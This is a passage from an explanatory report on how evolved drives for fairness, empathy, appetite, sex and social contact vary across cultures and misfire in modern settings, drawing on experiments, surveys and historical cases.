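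People disagreed most about inequality caused by luck. Norwegians left the least inequality after a lottery and the Chinese left the most. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes three views of fairness. Egalitarians consider inequality unfair whether it comes from luck or performance, meritocrats accept it only when it comes from performance, and libertarians accept it in both cases.

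Each participant saw only one version, so the study can estimate how common these views are in a country but can't classify individuals. For example, if 80% of people accept inequality due to better work and 30% accept inequality due to a lottery, then 20% are egalitarians, 30% libertarians and the remaining 50% meritocrats.

Meritocrats are more common in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between their share and the logarithm of national income per person. Norway and the United States, both rich, have similar shares of meritocrats, but Norway has more egalitarians and the United States has more libertarians.

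Bertil Tungodden, a Norwegian economist who co-wrote the study, described a follow-up in which adults divided rewards between children (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). Chinese adults accepted inequality due to luck between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while Norwegians accepted almost none. He also warned that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since people in some cultures believe everything happens for a reason.

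### Fair inequality and unfair equality

In *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017), Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argue that people object to unfairness, and that studies have often mistaken this for a dislike of inequality. If two people have done nothing to earn some money, an equal split is also the fair one, so researchers can't distinguish the two motives by testing only this case.

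In an experiment, Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson (2012) told children aged six to eight that two boys had cleaned their room and would get erasers as a reward. There were five erasers, and most children preferred to throw the fifth away so that neither boy would have more. When the children heard that one boy had worked harder, they gave him the fifth eraser.

Adults also choose some inequality for whole societies. When Michael Norton and Dan Ariely (2011) asked Americans to describe their ideal distribution of wealth, respondents gave the richest fifth about three times as much as the poorest fifth. This was far more equal than the actual distribution.

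The 60-country study supports Starmans and colleagues, since the cause of an inequality mattered so much. But people who prefer fairness can still disagree about whether a lottery is fair. A Norwegian may think the winner did nothing to deserve $6, while someone in China may think the lottery treated both workers alike and so gave neither a reason to complain.

### A motive or an institution

One explanation for fairness towards strangers is that people misapply feelings that evolved for relatives and long-term partners. On this view, a person who refuses $2 from a stranger is reacting as if the two would meet again. Henrich favours a rival explanation, that societies grew beyond small groups only after they developed norms for dealing with strangers, and that people came to care about these norms for their own sake. He accepts that people have an evolved social psychology but thinks markets,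 religions and other institutions extended it.

The differences between societies are hard to explain if people are simply misapplying feelings that evolved in foraging life. Everyone's ancestors were foragers, so people everywhere should misapply these feelings to strangers in the same way. People in the smallest communities should do so at least as often as anyone else, but they punished least.

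Games between anonymous players can't show how much the players care about fairness among people they know. A Tsimane farmer who accepts a 25% offer from an anonymous player may still resent a brother-in-law who keeps most of the fish they caught together. Foragers buy and sell very little, yet they share meat under detailed rules and mock hunters who boast. The Hadza often refused low offers in the games, so people don't need a market economy to reject them.

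Some evidence shows that experience can change people's fairness standards within a lifetime. *Attitudes to inequality* describes an American experiment that randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to preschool, a parenting programme or neither. More than two years later, the preschool group was more egalitarian than the comparison group. In Norway, most fifth-graders are egalitarians, but from seventh grade meritocrats are the largest group.

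The findings best fit an evolved motive that depends on a local standard of fairness. Children in all seven countries disliked getting less than others, which would be surprising if markets had created the whole motive. But a child can't judge from this motive alone whether one worker deserves $6, and a single evolved rule for dividing money would not produce offers of 26% in one society and 58% in another. People have to learn what counts as a fair share, just as they learn which skills earn respect.

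### Foragers, farmers and industrial societies

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris thinks that these standards have changed far more over time than surveys of living people can show. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that the way a society gets its energy largely determines how its members judge hierarchy. He summarizes these judgements roughly as follows:

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
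|---|---|---|---|
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Middling |
| Inequality between men and women | Middling | Good | Bad |

Morris begins by recalling an old man in a Greek village in 1982 who rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, he answered that she didn't have a donkey. The family seemed to see nothing wrong with this, but it shocked the visiting students.

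His explanation is that each way of life rewarded different values. Foragers moved often and owned little, so a would-be chief had few ways to control anyone. Farming societies needed people to clear land, dig canals and defend harvests, and those that accepted kings, lords and forced labour tended to defeat or outgrow those that didn't. Industrial economies do better when people can choose their work and buy what others make, so inherited rank gets in the way.

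Changing attitudes to subordination are the best historical evidence that a sense of fairness can drift. For several thousand years, most people lived in societies that taught them to accept subordination that foragers would have resisted. Much of the world then turned against it within about two centuries, too quickly for genetic change to explain. If the same drive can support equality, then serfdom, then equality again, it seems to have little fixed content.

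Several critics reply to Morris in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford objects that the values on record are mostly those of rulers, who had an interest in presenting hierarchy as natural. He also points to ancient Athens, a farming society whose male citizens governed themselves as equals. Morris treats trading cities like Athens as exceptions and argues that ordinary farmers often accepted hierarchy. Peasant rebels, for example, commonly blamed wicked officials and appealed to the king for justice.

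The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from those they would be right to hold. She argues that people who value something think it really is good, and would be disturbed to learn that they believed this only because it suited their economy. She suggests that people may have some ability to recognize what is right, which ideology distorted once farming allowed a few to gather wealth and power. Morris replies that there are no moral values apart from those people hold. Both can accept that farmers' judgements changed, but they disagree about whether farmers were mistaken.

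Morris's three categories are also broad. Foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had hereditary nobles and kept slaves, which he attributes to their unusually rich fisheries. David Graeber and David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that early peoples tried many political arrangements, and that some large early settlements show little sign of rulers. Norwegians and Americans both use fossil fuels but disagree about whether a lottery winner should keep all the money. Energy may therefore limit which values can last in a society, but still allow a wide range of them.

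### What counts as cheating

Morris thinks that evolution gave people some common concerns, including fairness, and that a society's source of energy changes how its members interpret them. He describes an "Old Deal" in farming societies, under which some people commanded, others obeyed, and each side had duties to the other. A peasant who accepted this arrangement could still accuse a lord of breaking it.

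In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), the political scientist James Scott argues that villagers in colonial Burma and Vietnam judged a landlord mainly by whether the rent left them enough to eat in a bad year. A family might need five sacks of rice a year and harvest 20 in a good year and ten in a bad one. If the landlord takes half, the family keeps ten sacks in a good year and five in a bad one. If he takes a fixed seven sacks, he gets less on average, but the family keeps 13 in a good year and only three in a bad one. On Scott's account, the fixed rent would seem more unjust because it lets the landlord eat while his tenants starve.

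English crowds in the eighteenth century accepted that some people were rich, but not that a dealer could charge whatever he liked for grain during a shortage. The historian E. P. Thompson (1971) described crowds that seized grain, sold it at what they considered a fair price and gave the money to the owner rather than keeping it.

The standard of fairness can change within a few minutes in a laboratory. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) had students compete in a quiz for the role of proposer. The winners offered less than proposers chosen at random, and responders accepted lower offers from them. The amount of money was the same, but the winners seemed to have earned a larger share.

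In all these cases people resented someone who took more than the local rules allowed. That objection has lasted through farming and industry, and people still direct it at partners, landlords and employers who do take more than others think they should. Described this way, the drive passes the target test, provided that we identify the local rules independently of what people complain about. It would fail if people stopped minding when a partner broke a division both had agreed was fair, but these studies include no example of such a society.

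People's views about which inequalities are unfair have changed a great deal. Most farming societies let a lord inherit his tenants' labour, which people in industrial societies would now call exploitation. Many of them think it fair for a talented programmer to earn ten times as much as a cleaner. A forager who expected every hunter to share his meat might well call that cheating.

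## Empathy extended to strangers and animals

People also care about beings who will never share food or work with them. They send money to earthquake victims on other continents and pay vets to operate on cats. Much of this comes from empathy, which here means concern at another's distress and a wish to relieve it. Understanding what someone feels is a separate ability, which even a torturer may have. Foragers mostly saw the distress of their own children, relatives and companions. Concern for a foreigner or a cat could therefore mean that the drive has generalized, that it is being triggered by mistake, or that people have learned a new concern from their culture.

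### What triggers empathy

Signs of distress can prompt even rats to help. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported in 2011 that rats learn to open a door to free a trapped cagemate. In later experiments, white rats also freed white strangers, but freed black-and-white strangers only after living with a black-and-white rat. White rats raised among black-and-white rats freed black-and-white strangers but left white ones trapped. They had apparently learned from their companions which rats to help.

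People also empathize more with members of their own group. Grit Hein and colleagues (2010) had Swiss football fans watch a supporter of their own team or a rival team receive painful shocks. The anterior insula, a brain region that responds to one's own pain, reacted more strongly when the victim supported the same team. Fans with a stronger reaction were more willing to take half the shocks themselves.

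The infant-like features that help trigger parental care also increase empathy for strangers and animals. Jack Levin, Arnold Arluke and Leslie Irvine (2017) gave 256 students a fictional news report about a baseball bat attack on a baby, a puppy, an adult dog or an adult human. Students felt the least empathy for the adult human.

A single identified victim may move people more than many anonymous ones, though the experimental evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave people $5 and asked for donations. Those who had read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who had read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and found no such difference. Outside the laboratory, one victim can still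 have a large effect. In September 2015, newspapers printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned off Turkey. The number of daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees then rose to about a hundred times that of the week before, but the surge faded within about six weeks.

The primatologist Frans de Waal traced empathy to parental care. A mammal that ignored her young when they were cold or hurt would have lost them, so selection favoured mothers who were troubled by their distress. The same response was useful among adults who depended on one another. A forager who fed an injured companion kept alive someone who might bring back meat the following year. A broad trigger probably did little harm, since most of the people a forager saw in distress were worth helping.

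### Four ways to reach a stranger

The philosopher Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) gives the best-known account of how concern spread further. Singer accepts that people evolved to care for kin and for partners who return favours, but thinks that reasoning took them beyond this. A villager who wants the best field will persuade nobody by saying that it suits him, so he has to offer a reason that would count equally for anyone else in his position. People who argue like this can eventually see that their village is only one among many, and that a reason to spare a neighbour is also a reason to spare a foreigner. By the same logic, animals' pain should count, because pain is bad for them too.

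Arguments do change some people's behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,143 Californian students to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. In the meat group, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the other group it stayed the same. The students could also watch a video in favour of vegetarianism, which may explain part of the drop.

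Another explanation for empathy toward strangers is trade and contact. Merchants need foreign customers to stay alive and trust them, and people who work with foreigners may come to see them as companions. After the war with Islamic State, Salma Mousa (2020) tested the effect of contact by adding Muslim players to randomly chosen Christian amateur football teams in northern Iraq. Christians on the mixed teams were more likely to be training with Muslims six months later, but they were not clearly more willing to mix with Muslims in other settings, such as a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul. Trade has also coexisted with great cruelty, as in the slave trade, and it can't explain why people protect wild animals such as foxes.

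Stories and news can expose people to the distress of strangers they never meet. The historian Lynn Hunt argued in 2007 that eighteenth-century novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, taught well-off readers to imagine a servant's feelings and so prepared them for the idea of human rights. Her claim is hard to test, but Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) tested the effect of news on disaster relief. They examined about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympics or other big news stories. The Olympics don't change how many people a flood has hurt, so news coverage must have influenced the decision.

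The drive may also be unchanged and simply misfiring. A photograph of a drowned boy or a puppy's face now carries cues that once came mostly from children and companions. Some Amazonian hunters kill monkeys for food and raise the orphaned young as pets, so people evidently didn't need books or philosophy to feel for an animal. If misfiring is the whole explanation, concern should depend more on an animal's appearance and familiarity than on its capacity to suffer. It often does, but there are exceptions. In 2022, Britain extended its animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and lobsters after scientists reviewed the evidence that they feel pain, even though few people are moved by a crab's appearance.

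These accounts are compatible. A photograph may lead someone to give money once, and an argument or a standing bank order may keep them giving after the feeling fades.

### Measuring the moral circle

The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in 1869 that concern begins with the family, then widens to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Writers now use the term "moral circle" for the set of beings whose interests count morally. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into a questionnaire in *Moral expansiveness*. People place each of 30 entities in an inner circle of those they feel personally responsible for (three points), in an outer circle (two), on the fringes (one) or outside the circle (zero), so totals range from 0 to 90.

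In the first sample, of 117 Americans, the average score was 44. Family and friends ranked highest, followed by other people, more sentient animals, the environment, less sentient animals and plants, and finally villains. In a later sample of 289, the total score correlated only weakly or moderately with empathy. Even after allowing for empathy and 16 other measures, it helped predict how willing people said they were to die to save others, from prisoners to coral reefs. The effect was small, and this willingness was self-reported, not tested.

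Very different people can also get the same total. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and excludes the other 15 scores 45, as does someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes.

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the questionnaire to 6,665 people through universities in 36 countries. The average score was 45.9, with a standard deviation of 13.2, and differences between countries explained only about 4% of the variation. Country averages typically differed from the overall average by less than three points (13.2 × √0.04 = 2.6), far less than the usual difference between two people from the same country.

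The political scientist Christian Welzel argues that people become more tolerant of outsiders when their own survival is less in doubt. This implies that people in rich, safe countries should have wider circles of moral concern, but neither national income nor the murder rate predicted how wide they were. The test is weak, because the students surveyed in a poor country may have grown up in comfort. Within countries, people who trusted others more had slightly wider circles, though Kirkland and colleagues point out that concern could just as easily lead to trust.

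Political views are a better predictor, at least in the United States. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) reported seven studies in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*. Among about 13,000 visitors to a research website, conservatism correlated at −0.41 with valuing peace and equality for everyone and at 0.46 with valuing national security. In a smaller study, 131 people divided a fixed number of points among 16 groups, from immediate family to everything in existence. Conservatives gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). When 263 other people could give as many points as they liked, this correlation fell to 0.14, and liberals and conservatives gave about the same total.

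A chart from this research was misread online as proof that liberals care more about strangers, or even rocks, than about their families. Participants had clicked on the ring that best showed how far their concern extended, so a click on an outer ring didn't mean that they cared less about those inside it. *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), by Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues, tested the claim in three samples of 1,000, 3,201 and 899 Americans. Liberals had wider circles of concern, but they too gave most concern to those closest to them, even when participants had only 100 points to share out. With limited points, liberals gave slightly less to family and friends than conservatives did. In *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026), Law says that ideology often explains just 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant beings.

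### Children who save the dogs

Children's choices in one experiment suggest that concern for other species does not widen over each person's life as Lecky thought it had in history. Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, recruited 622 participants, both adults and children aged five to nine, and asked them to imagine two sinking boats carrying different numbers of people, dogs or pigs. They could save only one boat. Almost all adults saved one person over 100 dogs, but 71% of children saved the dogs. Most children also saved ten pigs over one person. The result was similar when the researchers asked what a man who always does the right thing would do, so the children were not simply stating which animals they liked.

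Adults seem to give more weight than children do to whether a being is human, regardless of its intelligence. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) separated species from intelligence with a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so. American children were less likely than adults to save the person over the monkey even when the two were equally clever, and Spanish samples gave the same overall result.

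Both children and adults favoured humans over chimpanzees more than they favoured humans over dogs (Paruzel-Czachura et al., 2024), so children's sympathy doesn't depend simply on similarity. Chimpanzees are much closer relatives of ours than dogs are, but few people have lived with one. Familiarity also influenced the rats that freed strangers resembling their cagemates.

Concern for strangers can narrow with age too. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which children aged five to ten heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen. Younger children in all five countries thought any bystander had to help, even a stranger. Older children in Germany and the United States thought only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan mostly still thought strangers had to help, and those in Uganda thought so even more often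 than younger children did.

These results are evidence against the idea that people begin with narrow sympathies and have to reason their way to broader ones. They also suggest that culture can narrow concern as well as widen it. But a child who chooses to save ten imaginary pigs gives up nothing, and Marshall and colleagues suggest that young children may not yet understand that helping one person can mean not helping another. Adults also fill children's books with friendly animals and tell children to be kind to everyone, so even the youngest children's answers may partly reflect what they were taught.

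### Abolition, cruelty laws and foreign aid

Britain's campaign against slavery is the strongest historical evidence that people's concern widened to include strangers. In 1787, the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", an appeal to kinship with people most buyers would never meet. A print of the slave ship *Brookes* showed how tightly traders packed their captives. In 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

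Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years, which is hard to explain by commercial interest. However, they concluded that the leading abolitionists wanted above all to rid their own society of sin. Empathy probably helped persuade people to sign antislavery petitions, but religion and party politics turned those petitions into policy.

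Laws against cruelty to animals soon followed. An 1822 act made it an offence to beat or ill-treat cattle, horses and sheep, and in 1835 Parliament banned bull-baiting and cockfighting. Hunting foxes with hounds remained legal in England until 2005. Parliament banned some of the sports of the poor long before it restricted those of the rich, so the early laws didn't reflect concern for animals alone.

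Foreign aid shows how shallow concern for distant people can be. In 1970, the United Nations set rich countries a target of 0.7% of national income, but in 2024 the main donors gave 0.33%. Alberto Alesina and David Dollar (2000) found that aid went disproportionately to former colonies and political allies. In 2025, the United States closed its aid agency. Still, regular payments to foreigners the taxpayer will never meet would have made little sense to foragers or most kings.

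### Beings that left the circle

The essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that this history looks like steady expansion only because people forget who has dropped out. Ancient Greeks treated gods as beings whose wishes and property mattered, and consulted them on affairs of state. Snakes were sacred in many places and are now just animals. The dead have lost even more. When Bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, he paid for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, largely so they would pray for his soul. The biologist Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, wrote that it now says two prayers a year for Wykeham.

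Gwern also lists the unborn, future generations and prisoners. Rules on abortion and infanticide have changed back and forth over the centuries, and modern states run up debts and use up resources that later generations might have wanted. American prisons hold tens of thousands of people in solitary confinement, which can cause hallucinations and suicide. He asks whether we should call this a shifting circle rather than an expanding one.

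Many of these changes are in what people believe to be true. As C. S. Lewis remarked, people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, which was no more humane than ceasing to set mousetraps in a house without mice. Similarly, people who stopped honouring Apollo because they stopped believing in him didn't become less empathetic, and Greeks had honoured their gods largely out of fear and hope of reward anyway. The unborn are a harder case because people disagree about when a fetus can suffer and whether suffering is what matters. Prisoners are the clearest problem for the claim that empathy has expanded, since nobody doubts that they exist and feel pain.

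People now slaughter more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year, about ten for every living human and roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens, which typically spend their lives in crowded sheds. People may care no less about chickens than their grandparents did, since farmers have always killed them. But people have never caused so much animal suffering, and most of it came after they passed laws against cruelty. Empathy depends on visible distress, which shoppers don't see when they buy chicken breasts.

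War can quickly reverse concern for people. In September 1939, President Roosevelt appealed to the governments at war not to bomb civilians, which he called "inhuman barbarism". In March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people in a night. That August, 85% of Americans polled by Gallup approved of the use of atomic bombs on Japanese cities. Pets were also killed. According to the historian Hilda Kean, London's vets and animal charities killed some 400,000 cats and dogs at their owners' request in the first week of the war, although many owners thought this kinder than leaving them to air raids and hunger.

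Gwern suspects that modern mercy depends on safety and would disappear under a serious threat. World War II supports this view, but the drive to help strangers survived the war, and by 1946 Americans were mailing food parcels to hungry Germans. Fear and hatred had suppressed concern for the enemy, much as rivalry weakened the football fans' reaction to one another's pain, and that concern returned when the danger had passed.

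### Whose standard decides

If de Waal is right, we can define empathy's target without looking at modern charity, as the distress of one's own young and of companions on whom one depends. Most empathy still reaches this target, because people of every political outlook put those closest to them first. When people feel for a flood victim abroad or a wounded fox, they are responding to the cue in the absence of the target. Nothing about life in small groups suggests that selection favoured helping foxes, which is a reason not to broaden the target to "anyone who suffers" so that it includes these cases.

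On this evidence, concern for strangers and animals began as a harmless side effect of empathy's broad trigger. Culture then strongly influenced how far that concern extended. Campaigners and newspapers showed people distress they would not otherwise have seen, arguments extended concern to animals with no appealing features, and laws kept protections in place after the feeling had passed. Culture has also taught adults to value one human above 100 dogs.

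Whether empathy for strangers and animals counts as a failure depends on the standard. Suppose a woman finds an injured fox by the road and pays a vet to treat it. Her empathy has misfired if judged by what it evolved to do, because the fox is neither her child nor her companion. But she wanted to relieve the fox's pain and did, so learning why empathy evolved would give her no reason to regret paying the vet.

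A person's empathy can be judged by whether it works as selection shaped it and by whether it serves her own values. If she sends money after seeing a faked photograph of an orphan, her empathy fails by both standards, because there is no child to help. The two standards can also give different results. She may believe that the suffering of hens matters but feel nothing when she buys eggs from caged ones. Her empathy is then working as selection shaped it, since it didn't evolve to protect hens, but it fails by her own values.

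One weakness of judging a drive by its holder's values is that those values can change along with the drive's reach. A Londoner who enjoyed bull-baiting in 1750 felt no more for the bull than he thought he should, and so does a Londoner who would call the police today. Each would think the other was wrong. One could ask instead what the earlier person would have accepted after learning more. That test works for witch-hunting, which relied on false beliefs about witches, but everyone at a bull-baiting could already see that the bull was in pain. Singer would say that the spectators had failed to follow an argument that was open to them, though they might have heard it and kept watching.

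People who live after a change in moral concern therefore tend to approve of it, whether that concern has widened or narrowed. Most fellows of New College no longer believe in purgatory, so they may feel that they do no harm by leaving out the prayers Wykeham paid for to release a soul from it. Wykeham would have called the omission a betrayal.

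## Drives that persist but misfire

The drive to care for others can lead a woman to pay a vet to treat a fox, which does her no harm. Other drives hurt the people who have them, as when someone keeps eating long after food has stopped doing them any good. Biologists call such harm evolutionary mismatch.

### How a cue goes wrong

A drive can misfire when its cue appears without its target, as when sucralose supplies sweetness without energy. The cue can also be exaggerated, as in the many sodas and candies that are sweeter than almost any fruit. Or the target can be present without the cue, as when half-siblings meet as strangers because they didn't grow up together. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) uses a similar classification that isn't limited to drives. One of its examples of a missing cue is short-sightedness, which may develop because children's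 eyes get too little of the varied, moving scenery outdoors. In Guangzhou, Mingguang He and colleagues (2015) added 40 minutes of outdoor activity to the school day, and 30% of the children became short-sighted within three years, compared with 40% at other schools.

Sometimes a cue still prompts the same behaviour, but the behaviour has a different result. Contraception, for example, lets people act on sexual desire without conceiving. Li and colleagues give people's preference for tall, strong leaders as another example.

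Some researchers treat the effect on fitness and the effect on the person as separate questions. Birth control lowers fitness but gives people what they want, while hiring a nephew over a better applicant may raise fitness but hurt the business. They also call a changed cue a mismatch even if nobody is worse off, which is a broader definition than this report uses.

### Oversized eggs

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that an animal may respond to only a few features of an object. His 1948 paper, *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes David Lack's finding that a male robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Tinbergen called features like the red breast "sign stimuli". When he put a red wooden egg in a herring gull's nest, the gull began to sit on it,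 stopped to peck at it, and began to sit again, because the egg's shape triggered sitting and its colour triggered pecking.

An artificial object can have more of the feature that triggers an instinct than any natural object does. Tinbergen called such objects supernormal stimuli. He offered oystercatchers their own egg, a larger gull's egg and a model twice as long as the gull's egg, and they mostly chose the model. Barrett, in *Supernormal Stimuli*, describes birds that laid small, pale blue eggs with grey speckles but preferred to sit on giant, bright blue dummies with black polka dots.

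His pupil Gerard Baerends took about 200 fake eggs to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared little about colour or spots and ignored flat eggs, but worked hard to retrieve big, rounded ones.

A simple rule can produce this behaviour. Suppose a gull's eggs weigh between 70 and 100 grams, and the heavier ones hatch more often. A gull that always prefers the bigger egg will choose the one more likely to hatch. Selection would not favour an upper limit on this preference, because no gull has ever encountered a one-kilogram egg.

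Makers of artificial objects can also combine signs. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* explains that if several signs add to the same response, an object with all of them may trigger it more strongly than almost anything in nature. Chocolate, which *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives as an example of a supernormal stimulus, combines sugar with fat. Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) found that hungry people bid more for snacks containing both fat and carbohydrate than for equally familiar and calorific snacks containing only one.

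Some classic results are less clear-cut than their reputation suggests. Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on their parent's beak. *Tinbergen revisited* points out that in Tinbergen's original data the chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though people often cite his experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

### Appetite

A taste for sweetness led foragers to fruit, yams and honey, and a taste for fat led them to the food with the most energy per gram. They had to walk, dig or climb for most of what they ate, and a good day might come before several bad ones, so it usually made sense to eat more than they needed when food was plentiful. People still have the same appetite in places where food is now plentiful every day.

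Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, spending two on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. They could eat as much as they liked, and the meals offered on the two diets contained the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. People ate about 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. According to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, they gained 0.9 kilograms on that diet and lost 0.9 on the unprocessed one, and fat made up a little under half of the gain.

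*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* suggests that participants ate too much because processed food is soft, quick to eat and dense in energy. It notes that they rated the two sets of meals as equally pleasant, so the ultra-processed food does not seem to have been supernormally delicious. Someone who stops after 500 grams gets 500 calories from food with one calorie per gram, and 1,000 from food with two. However, *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reanalysed the meals in Hall's trial and found that participants adjusted to some extent for the calories in energy-rich ones.

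Hall has since run a trial with four diets, which he described in an interview with CSPI, an American consumer group. People again overate on ultra-processed food that was dense in calories and included many "hyperpalatable" items, which combine fat, sugar, salt or starch in proportions that encourage eating. They did not overeat on an ultra-processed diet that was low in both calorie density and hyperpalatable items, though it contained plenty of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. Processing itself therefore seems to matter less than these two properties, which manufacturers usually give processed food.

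Other trials have found smaller effects. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025) gave 55 English adults two eight-week diets that followed official nutrition advice. They lost 2.1% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.1% on the ultra-processed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* cites a trial of 43 men whose energy intake didn't differ between diets, but the trial also assigned them adequate or excess calories, so it was a poor test of how much they would choose to eat. According to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, the longest of these trials lasted eight weeks, which is too short to show how people become obese over decades.

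About 13% of American adults were obese in the early 1960s, compared with 40% in 2021–2023. The World Health Organization estimates that 16% of the world's adults were obese in 2022, more than double the share in 1990. In 2025, UNICEF reported that for the first time more of the world's school-age children and teenagers were obese (9.4%) than underweight (9.2%).

On the target test, overeating is a different kind of failure from drinking diet soda. A man who eats a whole pizza gets the energy that appetite evolved to seek, but his appetite continues after he has eaten enough.

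People can now weaken the drive to eat with drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. The natural hormone reduces hunger but breaks down within minutes, while semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, lasts for about a week. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) found that when people with obesity could eat freely, they ate 24% less on semaglutide than on a placebo, and they had fewer cravings. John Wilding and colleagues (2021) gave 1,961 adults either semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks. Those on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight, compared with 2.4% on the placebo. One could call the drug a supernormal stimulus too, since it exaggerates the signal that someone has just eaten.

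These drugs don't change the drive permanently. A year after participants in Wilding's trial stopped the injections, they had regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost. But enough people now take such drugs that the national obesity rate may be falling as a result. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 12.4% of American adults said they had injected one to lose weight. The obesity rate, based on self-reported height and weight, had fallen to 37.0% from a peak of 39.9% in 2022.

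### Pornography and the decline in sexual activity

Pornography presents the visual cues of a willing partner when no partner is present. In 2025, the British regulator Ofcom estimated that about 14 million people in the UK watch it online. Other primates also respond to sexual images. Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt (2005) found that male macaques would give up some fruit juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters.

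Watching pornography fails the target test, since sexual desire evolved to pick out partners. This matters more if pornography replaces sex with a real person, and many people suspect it does, because sexual activity has declined. Peter Ueda and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of American men aged 18 to 24 who had not had sex in the past year rose from 19% in 2000–2002 to 31% in 2016–2018. The Institute for Family Studies, using the same national survey, reported that 24% of adults under 30 had not had sex in the year before the 2024 survey, twice the share in 2010. The survey moved partly online in 2021, which might explain part of the latest rise.

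The decline in sex is well established, but its link to pornography isn't. If pornography were replacing partners, we would expect people to masturbate more as they had less sex. Debby Herbenick and colleagues (2022) found that both had declined among Americans aged 14 to 17. Between 2009 and 2018, the share who reported no sexual activity, alone or with someone else, rose from 29% to 44% among boys and from 50% to 74% among girls. Teenagers may have become less willing to report masturbation, but their willingness would have had to fall sharply to explain a change this large.

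In Britain, Kaye Wellings and colleagues (2019) found that the decline in how often people had sex was steepest among those over 25 and those who were married or living together. These people had partners, so tiredness, work and evenings on phones are plausible explanations. Scott South and Lei Lei (2021) attributed much of the decline in casual sex among young Americans to less drinking and, among men, to more computer gaming.

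Pornography might also make real partners seem less attractive by comparison. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which men who had seen ten photographs of attractive women felt less committed to their own partners. But when Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues (2017) repeated a well-known related experiment three times, men who had seen nude centrefolds did not love their partners any less.

### Social feeds and artificial companions

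A forager who was alone for long was in danger, and one the group disliked risked being left alone. People therefore want company and approval, and being without company feels something like hunger. Livia Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 people spend ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. After the isolation, a region of the midbrain responded to pictures of people socializing much as it responded to pictures of food after the fast.

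Social media once consisted largely of news from friends. In November 2025, the judge in a US antitrust case against Meta found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram looking at friends' posts. Most of the rest is video by strangers, who look into the camera and talk as a friend would but don't know the viewer exists.

The average harm from these feeds seems to be small. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid thousands of people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who left for only a week, those who left Facebook improved in emotional state by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, and those who left Instagram by 0.04. But six weeks may be too short to rebuild a social life, and people who leave on their own still have friends who make plans online.

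Fear of missing out may keep many people on social media platforms. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) found that American students would need to be paid about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But the average student would pay $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave it. The students used TikTok partly because they feared missing out, and would have been happier if it had gone away.

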